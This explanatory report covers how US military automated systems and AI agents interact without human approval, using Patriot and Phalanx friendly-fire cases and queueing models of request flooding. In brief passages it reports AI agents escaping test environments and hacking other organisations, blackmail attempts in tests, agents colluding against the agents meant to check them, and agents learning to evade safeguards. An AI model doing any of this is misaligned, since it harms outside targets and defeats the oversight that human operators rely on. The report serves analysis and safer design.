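# Military AI systems that act on each other without human approval: how it goes wrong and how people keep control

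## What machine-to-machine interaction is, and where armed forces use it

Machine-to-machine interaction happens when one automated system's output changes what another does, with no person deciding in between. For example, a thermostat switches on a boiler. In armed forces, these systems may track stocks, book transport, monitor a network for intruders or sort intelligence reports. During 2026 the United States military has also been adding AI agents in large numbers. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools or other systems.

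Connected systems can each work properly and still produce a result that nobody intended. A program that repeats its request whenever an answer is late can overload the service it depends on. Automatic ordering can turn a small rise in demand into a large, unnecessary order at the factory. One wrong entry can spread through every system that reads it, and an automatic reply to an opponent's system can trigger an automatic reply in return. These failures arise from the interaction between systems, so engineers who test one system at a time will tend to miss them.

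### One request, three machines

In a hypothetical supply depot, a stock-monitoring agent detects that the number of truck tyres has dropped below a set level and sends a transport agent a request for forty more. The transport agent queries a route service for the fastest open route and its travel time, then books a truck. This example includes two machine-to-machine interactions. The stock agent's request triggered the transport agent, and the route service's answer determined which truck it booked. The route service may be an ordinary program rather than an agent, computing the same answer from the same map every time.

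Such a system can run with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. The transport agent prepares the booking, and a supply sergeant has to confirm it before any truck moves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The agent books the truck, and the sergeant sees the booking on her screen and can cancel it until departure. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the action in time. The truck leaves at three in the morning, and the sergeant finds the trip in the log hours later.

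Whether the sergeant is on the loop or out of it depends as much on how long she has to step in as on the system's design. The four hours between booking and departure give her plenty of time. If the same software blocked a network connection instead of booking a truck, it would act in a fraction of a second, too quickly for her to stop it even with a screen and a stop button. Such a link, where a change in one system reaches the other before anyone can step in, is an example of tight coupling.

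Each role applies to a single action, and a chain contains several. If the sergeant must sign every dispatch, the chain has a human in the loop at its end, and her commander can truthfully report that a person approves every delivery. But by the time the form reaches her, software has requested forty tyres, set the priority and chosen the road, all without anyone's approval. She sees only one plausible trip, and she cannot tell from the form whether the stock agent missed a full shelf. Her refusal would also come too late to prevent some effects. The transport agent may already have held a truck for this job and delayed another unit's, and its queries have used some of the route service's capacity.

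### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" is a poor guide to what a system in a chain can do. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that vendors apply it to anything from a simple chat assistant to a system that starts actions, coordinates with other systems and runs for long periods without direct supervision. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" may therefore receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than anyone realised. CSIS recommends that defence agencies ask more specific questions, such as what a system can start without approval and whether it works with other agents.

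In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) distinguish autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the ability to act and decide independently. Agency comes in degrees and increases with the complexity of the environment and the goal, and with the system's ability to carry out work independently and adapt. By these definitions, a script that closes the same kind of form every night is autonomous but has almost no agency. An agent built on a language model can break a goal into subtasks, choose its tools and change its plan when something fails, so its next message to another system is much harder to predict than a script's.

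Rickli and Knappe's judgement in April 2026 that agents had turned out rather limited in their effectiveness is now out of date. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that by August several leading AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. An OpenAI model attacked one of the targets, the machine learning company Hugging Face, without anyone intending it.

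### What the American forces run

The programmes described here are all American, so they do not show how far China, Britain or other NATO members have gone with machine-to-machine interaction.

Most of the agents are on GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon has offered its staff commercial AI models since December 2025. On 10 March 2026 Google added a tool called Agent Designer, which Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, presented as a way for civilian and military staff to build agents for unclassified work. The user describes a task in ordinary language and the tool writes the agent. By mid-April staff had built more than 103,000 agents and run over 1.1 million sessions, according to a Pentagon official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one use of one agent by one person. The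 official put the weekly rate at about 180,000 sessions, or fewer than two per agent, and since a popular agent may account for thousands, many others must be idle. The highest count comes from a page sponsored by Google, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which puts the total at more than half a million.

These agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, describe images and analyse financial data. A person should review each draft before submitting it, but Breaking Defense's account suggests that this is an instruction to users and that the software does not enforce it. The same account describes agents that work for one user at a time and mentions none that call on each other. That may change. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI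 officer, said at a conference in September that the department was considering how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping their workflows. At the same conference James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them almost daily, and that frontier models would also spread to the secret and top-secret networks. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger figure from another senior official. The two officials were probably counting different things, since the number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the platform.

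The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies the forces with fuel, food and spare parts, shows how the label "agentic" can mislead. In September Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reported nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously there. Ten months earlier the agency's own writer, Molinaro (2025), in *LEAD-ing the future of logistics*, also counted nearly 200 bots but called them robotic process automation, meaning scripts that repeat a fixed sequence of steps. DLA has run such bots unattended since 2018. The manager of the bot programme told Han (2024), in *DLA Land and Maritime embraces Digital Business Transformation*, that they have "an IQ of zero" and do exactly what people have told them to do. Most of the bots Konkel reported are probably the same scripts under a newer name, though DLA may have since rebuilt some of them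 on language models.

Scripts can still interact with other machines. Some DLA bots close certain discrepancy reports automatically, and *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) lists others that route referrals, notify suppliers and clean up records after a contract award. No person approves each step. When the system at the other end also responds automatically, the exchange is machine-to-machine interaction, just as it would be with an AI agent. The uses DLA has described for its AI agents are more modest and mostly still to come. In March, its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, spoke of a "digital employee" as something for the future (Defense Logistics Agency, 2026, *A conversation with the chief information officer*). In August, the head of DLA's new transformation centre said the agency was pulling all its data into one cloud platform, where agents could run in the background and flag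 matters for staff (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*).

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, works much closer to combat. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The contractors include Lumbra and Palantir. The Pentagon says the network does not select or strike targets by itself, which is the step that its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, addresses. On that description, Agent Network works like the sergeant's dispatch form, but with far higher stakes. A person makes the final decision after software has searched the feeds, dropped most of what it found and worded the choices. Defense One did not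 report whether the agents pass findings to one another.

### Agents on the Army's own networks

Project Griffin goes further than any of these in acting without approval. The Army wants a system called IRON (Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node) that takes in alerts from its many network sensors, separates real threats from false alarms and carries out the defence itself. According to *Army seeks Project Griffin*, Intelligence Community News' summary of the solicitation, IRON would send commands to existing security tools to isolate a computer or block traffic when hostile or abnormal behaviour crosses a set threshold. This is machine-to-machine interaction by design, from sensor to IRON to security tool. The Army received more than 100 submissions to its August call. Harper (2026) reported on 28 October in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that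 the Army had picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology.

The solicitation, as DefenseScoop described it, covers seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. Administrators must be able to set and adjust the "confidence thresholds" that govern each level of response. They must also have a master kill switch that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an undo function that reverses commands already carried out. These controls put a human on the loop for the more serious actions. For the quick ones, the main safeguard seems to be the undo function, which works only after the fact and reverses the command but not its consequences. In the depot example, if IRON wrongly isolated the computer that runs the route service, the transport agent would stop receiving answers. Restoring the connection ten minutes later would not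 undo the delay to trucks that should have left in the meantime.

Army officials have left open how independent the finished system will be. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He also acknowledged that there are unsettled policy and legal questions.

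Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026, with about ten people, to build agents for particular jobs such as data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that by August the command was running 17 agent-based elements that searched the Defense Department's network every day. He added that people remained responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agent assume risk on its own behalf. In October he told an Army conference that the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The agents train in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and move onto the Army's network over time. Human operators check their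 work and retrain them before the next task.

Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed yet, and that the command intends to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents learn, so the present arrangement is a starting point. Neither account of the task force describes its agents handing work to each other. But a team that divides its labour among analysts and data engineers would normally have to pass work between them, and if every member is an agent, those handovers are machine-to-machine interactions unless a person checks each one.

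The US Army also plans an offensive programme for autonomous hacking agents, according to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 20 October 2026). The article quotes one expert's worry: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?"

### Why armed forces automate

Speed is the reason officials give most often, and in network defence it is a good one. An Army product manager told DefenseScoop that the Army responds to threats "at the human speed" and needs to respond at machine speed. In April the Army brought technology companies to the Pentagon to work through a hypothetical crisis in the Indo-Pacific. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), the companies considered how AI agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks. Pugh said the opponent in the exercise launched thousands of automated attacks at once. Analysts could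 not approve a response to each of those in time. An earlier exercise had already led to a project on AI-driven supply chain management, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

In supply, speed is a weaker reason to let machines act without human approval. A truck takes hours to arrive even if software saves ten minutes of paperwork, so a person has time to check. Supply officials tend to cite competition instead. Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) quotes Roberts on the need to keep up with China and Russia.

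The other main reason is a shortage of staff, and the better figures on this come from logistics. DLA estimates that its bots save 300,000 work hours a year, which is the labour of about 150 people at roughly 2,000 hours each. One DLA office received more than 3,000 requests for assistance a month, and an employee had to assign each one by hand. Eubank says the cyber workforce needs augmenting and calls agents the fastest and easiest way to do it. Reports to Congress are another burden. Fortune (2026) cites a count by government auditors of about 1,400 reports required from the Defense Department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. It also quotes an official who expected AI to draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200, though the official was giving an illustration, not a measurement.

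These officials less often cite lost communications as a reason for autonomy. The argument is that a system that has lost contact with its operators must either act alone or stop, which is a serious consideration for a drone under jamming. It doesn't apply in the same way to agents that run on networks, because they need the connection themselves. In *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026), Roberts warned that adversaries can disable AI tools by attacking connectivity.

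Computing power also limits how far automation can go, because several systems share a limited supply. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and Eubank said that the Army would never have enough.

One Defense Department intelligence security official, who has no direct part in Agent Network, spoke enthusiastically to Defense One about letting people build their own agents, but conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This official is a single anonymous source, and others disagree, pointing to a hard-working test team and to the formal security authorisation that the GenAI.mil agents hold. But that authorisation, as an official explained it to Breaking Defense, certifies how the agents handle information. It does not cover what one agent's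 output may cause another system to do. The number of agents also supports the first official's concern. Army Cyber Command can review the limits on 17 groups of agents every day, but nobody can do that for 103,000 agents whose makers did not need to know how to program.

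## Finding out which systems can affect each other

Before anyone connects automated systems or approves a connection, somebody has to work out which systems can affect which others. The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of systems. Army Cyber Command's 17 agent-based elements have 272 possible one-way links (17 × 16), and the 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil have about 10.6 billion. On a platform of that size, whoever maps the links has to treat all agents with the same permissions as one entry and concentrate on the services they share. Someone mapping a single depot or headquarters can realistically list everything.

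### Drawing the map

The mapper starts with a table that has one row for each system, including sensors and ordinary programs as well as AI agents, and answers five questions about each:

1. What does it read? This includes physical signals, such as radar echoes, as well as messages and databases.
2. What can it change? For an AI agent, the answer is everything its permissions allow, because an agent that chooses its own tools may do tomorrow what it has never done before.
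3. What does it share with other systems? Computing time, bandwidth, radio spectrum, electrical power and the attention of the person who approves requests all count.
4. How fast does it act?
5. Who owns it, in the sense of being able to change its settings or switch it off?

The mapper then draws an arrow from one system to another wherever the first can change something that the second reads. Design documents usually show most of these connections. The mapper also adds arrows for shared resources. If two systems draw on the same limited supply, heavy use by either can slow the other, even if they never exchange a message.

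Three features of the finished drawing need attention. A circle of arrows is a possible feedback loop, in which a system's output returns to it as input through other systems. The mapper can find tight coupling by comparing how fast each effect arrives with how fast a person could step in. Some arrows will be missing from every design document, and usually nobody is responsible for those.

For each arrow, the mapper can borrow questions from accident investigation. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies a nine-step method by the engineer Nancy Leveson to one of the Patriot cases described below. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen in several ways: a necessary command was missing, came at the wrong time or stopped too soon; an unsafe command was sent; or the receiver did not follow a correct one. Investigators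 use this list to work out what happened, and a mapper can use it beforehand to ask what each failure would do. Leveson also holds that accidents happen most often when a controller's picture of the process no longer matches the process, so it helps to record the assumptions about the sender that each receiving system depends on.

### Five systems and one server

The following example is hypothetical. It adds a drone-warning system and a network-defence agent to the depot from the previous section.

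| System | Reads | Can change | Shares | Acts within | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent | Shelf counts | Requests for transport | Depot network | Minutes | Supply company |
| Transport agent | Requests, routes | Truck bookings | Depot network | Seconds | Transport company |
| Route service | Road map | Answers to route queries | Depot network, server | Under a second | Engineers |
| Drone-warning system | Cameras, radar | Alarms in the guardroom | Depot network, server | Seconds | Air-defence battery |
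| Network-defence agent | All traffic on the depot network | Blocks on any connection | Depot network, server | Under a second | Cyber unit |

Five systems have 20 possible one-way links, and the "reads" and "can change" columns show 11 of them. The stock agent triggers the transport agent, which sends queries to the route service and receives answers. The network-defence agent watches the other four systems and can block any of them. The drawing shows no direct link between the drone-warning system and the stock agent, transport agent or route service.

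The "shares" column, however, shows that the drone-warning system analyses its video on the same server that computes the routes. One morning a large flock of birds crosses the cameras, and the video analysis takes up most of the server's computing time. The route service now takes nine seconds to answer. The transport agent repeats any query that has gone unanswered for three seconds, so the number of queries rises (the next section deals with this kind of overload). The network-defence agent classifies the burst as abnormal and begins a detailed analysis of the traffic, also on the shared server. This slows the route service further and produces more repeated queries. The feedback loop exists only because the systems share a server, and it ends when the network-defence agent blocks the transport agent as a suspected intruder.

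Birds have kept the tyres from leaving the depot, even though every program worked to its specification. The sequence could take less than a minute, too fast for the sergeant to intervene, and she would have no reason to suspect the cameras. The server has no row of its own in the table because nobody thought of it as a system. It is safer to give every shared resource its own row, with a named owner who knows which systems depend on it.

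### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

Two systems can affect each other without a data connection if one can detect and react to what the other does. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces on Faylakah Island with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles off its port side. Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. Jarrett carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and its crew had set it to engage automatically. The gun fired a quick burst at the chaff and hit the battleship. Missouri's former executive officer said four rounds hit the ship, according to the Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through the thin upper metal of a bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

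Accounts differ on what set off the chaff. The Department of Defense places the burst during the engagement in which a British destroyer shot down a real Iraqi Silkworm missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, in a false alarm, after the crew of another British ship saw smoke from an oil well and warned of a probable missile. TWZ adds that Jarrett's gun had not fired at the real Silkworm because it was out of range. TWZ's version is more detailed and probably better. If it is right, Jarrett's gun fired only at a friendly ship's decoy that day.

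The Pentagon account describes the gun as having "malfunctioned" but identifies no fault. The gun may have had one, or the chaff may have met the software's criteria for a target. Either way, one ship's defence set off another's without anyone approving it.

A map drawn from network diagrams would have missed this link, since the two systems exchanged no data. A table like the one described above would have included it if the mapper had counted physical signals. Missouri's chaff launcher changes what nearby radars detect, and Jarrett's gun uses radar echoes to find targets and fires within seconds. Someone reading the table could also have asked what lies behind the chaff when the gun fires. Finding out whether the gun would treat chaff as a target would still have required a test with both systems present.

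### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose software classifies the objects on its radar. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, lists 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The first friendly-fire engagement killed the crew of a British Tornado on 22 March, and the second killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

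The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The aircraft's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that it is friendly, did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew had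 about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list of causes is more useful for mapping which systems can affect each other, because several of the causes are missing or weak links between systems. The list does not include radar interference.

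*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a different failure in the F/A-18 case. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby to get a second look before any shot. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

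#### Did neighbouring radars create the false track?

It is well established that Patriot radars displayed missiles that were not there. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, describes seeing this happen repeatedly in Kuwait before the invasion. His sources told him that one battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once on the day after the F/A-18 was lost. The cause is less certain. Hawley attributes the false track of 2 April to "radar electromagnetic interference", but that phrase does not identify which transmitter was responsible.

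Postol gives a more specific explanation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two similar radars track the same aircraft in the same mode, one may receive the echo of the other's pulse, mistake it for its own and compute a false distance. The error is half the distance that light travels in the time between the two pulses, adjusted for the different positions of the radars. In a simplified calculation, a timing difference of seven microseconds shifts the aircraft's apparent position by about one kilometre. If the difference grew by seven microseconds every second, the false target would appear to move at about a kilometre per second, or three times the speed of sound. Riggs gives this as the upper limit for the speed of the Iraqi missiles.

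This shows that the mechanism could work but not that it operated on 2 April, as Postol acknowledges in his title. There is little evidence to settle the question. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, wrote in its public summary that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, and the summary does not mention interference. The board's full report is classified.

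The accounts disagree on whether the track was a ghost or the aircraft itself. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all misidentified the F/A-18. Hawley's 2007 report also says the aircraft was misclassified, but his 2017 paper describes a false track with no missile behind it. Postol's mechanism could reconcile the two, since his ghosts begin as echoes from a real aircraft. Interference probably caused the false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18. It is plausible but unproven that the interference came from a neighbouring Patriot radar, and there is no good evidence that interference played any part in the loss of the Tornado.

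If Postol is right, several sensors can seem to confirm a missile that does not exist. Ghosts of this type appear only when a second radar is operating nearby, and batteries that pass tracks to each other can spread one error across many screens. Riggs's sources said the symbol on the screen indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, which made it more credible, but that agreement could have come from the link between the batteries rather than from a real missile.

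#### What a map would have shown

A map of the Patriot deployment would have listed radio spectrum as a resource shared by similar radars in the same area. That alone would have justified switching on neighbouring batteries together and looking for false tracks. The map would also have shown that some assumed links did not exist. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's air-defence ships were far less connected than people tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, states that units worked out how to combine with other Patriot battalions "on the fly", and that sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share reports of the anomalies they saw with each other.

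No map could have shown other causes, such as that the Tornado's transponder would lose power in flight or what the officer at battalion level believed about the firing mode. A map also doesn't show how likely an error is. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units. The Defense Science Board reckoned that this gave batteries millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. Friendly fire alone does not prove that systems interacted badly. When Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause, pending an investigation.

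### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will produce accidents however well people build and run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot see or did not expect. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly because there is little slack to absorb it. When a system has both properties, several small failures, each harmless alone, will eventually combine into an accident that no single part explains. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may be rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. The launcher setting on 2 April is an example.

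The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres seemed to be both complex and tightly coupled, yet they had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of small errors and a habit of letting the person who knows most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop flight operations. Perrow's supporters doubted that these organisations were complex and tightly coupled enough for the theory to apply. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons and mostly sided with Perrow, after finding a long series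 of near-accidents from which the organisations handling the weapons had learned too little.

The Patriot losses give some support to each side. They were foreseeable, which counts against a strong reading of Perrow. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, and Hawley had written a paper in 1992 that, in the words of an Army investigator, "predicted everything". But the Army did not act on the warnings. It cut training and put less experienced crews in charge, so it lacked most of what the Berkeley group considered essential.

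On the same night, about 100 miles to the south, another battery's radar showed the F/A-18's lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs, the officers had orders to launch but checked the flight data first and held their fire. They had more time to check because their battery was further to the rear. The two theories come closest to agreeing about time, because good crews can catch an error only if they see it before it takes effect. If a map shows a loop in which every link acts faster than a person can, an engineer has to slow or cut one of the links, because better training will not make the loop safe.

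### Safe alone, unsafe together

McCarthy, following Leveson, differs from both in treating reliability and safety as separate properties. An accident can happen even when no part has failed. Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how the parts interact and no single part has it.

Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva apply the idea of emergence to AI agents in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They define emergence loosely as behaviour or capabilities that differ in kind from those of the component parts, as an ant colony's differ from a single ant's. They mainly argue that agents which each behave as intended may still behave badly together. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite tests in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail, but those involved a single agent and have no bearing on interaction. They also cite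 more relevant reports, of two AI systems developing their own language and of groups of language models forming social conventions without central direction. These show that new behaviour can arise between agents, though neither case did any harm.

The depot example and the Phalanx burst are emergent in McCarthy's sense, and careful mapping can reveal the links behind them. Emergence in the SIPRI sense is harder to anticipate. If agents learned from each other how to get round their safeguards, a danger raised in the essay, the table the mapper had already filled in would not include that behaviour.

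A more detailed classification comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve:

- Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- Conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion means that agents cooperate where people do not want them to, for instance in a market.

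The Phalanx burst was miscoordination, since both ships were defending the same force. In a hypothetical case of miscoordination between AI agents, two programs defend one network. The first isolates a computer that an intruder has entered. The second detects a lost connection and reroutes a headquarters' traffic through another computer, which the first also isolates moments later. Each response is reasonable on its own, but together they cut off the headquarters.

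The SIPRI essay illustrates conflict with a scenario in which one state's agent attacks networks and another state's agent defends them. The attacker learns that more aggressive attacks work better, the defender learns that striking back protects it better, and the exchange escalates. Both agents may be doing what their owners want. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each agent with its own side does not prevent conflict when the sides' interests diverge. Conflict can also arise within one army if two units' agents compete for the same trucks.

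Collusion has received less attention in the military setting. Suppose two suppliers use AI agents to bid for an army's monthly tyre contract. Each agent learns that undercutting the other leads to lower prices the next month, and both settle on high bids without exchanging a message. Any single bid would look reasonable to an auditor. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, cites research that says collusion can arise even among agents that are supposed to oversee others, although each follows its own rules. An army that uses one agent to check another's work should therefore not assume the checker is independent without testing it.

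According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), nobody can predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents from safety tests on single agents. That seems right for collusion, which exists only between agents, but it is too strong for some cascades. Someone who knew that the Phalanx fired automatically at certain radar echoes, and that chaff produces radar echoes, could have suspected that one ship's Phalanx might fire at another ship's chaff without testing the two ships together.

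The classification has a gap because it assumes that agents have goals. A route service has no meaningful goals, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with objectives. For AI agents, though, the classification suggests a sixth question for the table: what has the owner told or trained the system to achieve? If two linked agents have the same goal, the mapper should check whether they know enough about each other's actions. If their goals differ, someone with authority over both has to set limits, which is impossible when one of them belongs to an opponent. If one agent is meant to compete with or check another, the mapper should ask what both would gain by cooperating. The answers change whenever an owner rewrites an instruction or gives an agent a new tool, so each owner has to report such changes to whoever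 keeps the map.

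## Keeping one system from flooding a shared network or computing service

The depot's trucks stood still because a transport agent kept repeating its queries to a server that was already busy. This is an example of request flooding, in which one or more systems send more requests than a shared service can handle and the service gets worse for all its users. It can happen without an attacker, since every request may be legitimate.

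### How legitimate requests disable a service

A service slows down well before it runs out of capacity. Requests arrive unevenly, so some have to wait even if the server is idle part of the time. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with a single server and random arrival and processing times, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both measured in requests per second. The worked examples in this section use a hypothetical server that can answer 100 requests a second. If 80 arrive each second, the average answer takes 1/20 of a second, or 50 milliseconds. At 95 arrivals it takes 200 milliseconds, and at 99 a full second. Going from 80 to 99 adds less than a quarter to the load and makes the delay twenty times as long. At 100 or more the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts.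 (A queue of forms awaiting a person's approval behaves in much the same way.)

Now suppose that ten agents share the server and each sends 8 requests a second. One of them jumps to 200, perhaps because someone has told it to check the route for every truck in the region. The total is now 272 requests a second, of which the server can answer 100, or about 37 per cent. If it takes requests in order of arrival and discards whatever does not fit in the queue, every agent gets answers to about 37 per cent of its requests, so the agent that sends the most gets the most answers. The busy agent receives about 73.5 answers a second. The other nine, which are still sending 8 requests each, together receive about 26.5 of the 72 answers they need.

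A queue with no maximum length would not help. It would avoid refusals, but the backlog would grow by 172 requests a second, and after one minute a new request would wait about 103 seconds.

A rate limit, which caps how many requests one system may make in a given time, solves this problem. With a limit of 10 requests a second for each agent, the service answers 10 from the busy agent and all 72 from the other nine each second, taking 56 milliseconds on average. But if all ten agents reach the limit at once, arrivals equal capacity and the queue grows again. A limit of 9 a second would keep the average delay to 100 milliseconds even if all ten agents reached it.

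### Why overload can outlast its cause

A service can stay overloaded after a surge ends because the senders' reaction to the overload prolongs it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern a metastable failure. It has a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, and a sustaining effect that keeps the service in its bad state after the trigger has gone. The sustaining effect is usually retries.

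Suppose the same server receives 80 new requests a second, which it can normally meet. A short surge fills the queue, and answers start to arrive after the senders have stopped waiting for them. The server still processes these abandoned requests. If they use 40 per cent of its capacity, it can give only 60 useful answers a second to the 80 new requests. The agents retry each failure up to three times.

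Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail. Each fresh request then leads to 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ attempts on average, and the probability that all four attempts fail and the request is lost is *p*⁴. The server can satisfy 60 of every 80 fresh requests, so a quarter of them never get an answer. *p*⁴ must therefore settle at one quarter, which makes *p* about 0.71 and gives about 205 attempts a second.

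The surge may have ended hours ago, but 205 attempts a second keep the queue full, which delays answers and leads to more retries. The same server with the same demand can therefore stay in either of two states, one in which everything works and one in which a quarter of the requests fail.

A cap on retries gets the server out of the bad state. If retries may not exceed 10 per cent of fresh demand, the load is at most 88 requests a second. The server works through 100 a second, including abandoned requests, so the backlog shrinks by 12 a second until answers arrive on time and the waste stops. Without the cap, operators would have to cut fresh demand below about 62 requests a second before the queue began to drain. The figure of 40 per cent is an assumption, and the real figure can be worse. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a classic single-server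 case in which useful work stays near zero long after the surge.

Spare capacity alone does not prevent flooding. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could answer 10 requests a second and normally received 5. The client waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. They raised the load to 15 a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server was still stuck when the simulation ended half an hour later, but with room for 35 it recovered. This is probably because a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the client waits, so the server spends its time on requests that have already timed out. A queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds. Whoever sets up a shared service should therefore keep the queue short enough for the server to clear before its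 clients time out.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to components that would each recover from a shock if they were alone, but whose reactions to it disrupt one another. In the paper's model of a retry storm, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones, and the client resends every request still unanswered after four steps. A long enough surge leaves the server busy acknowledging duplicates. The paper's preferred remedy is to serve original requests before retries, so that all 30 new requests get through at each step and the server can still handle 5 from the backlog.

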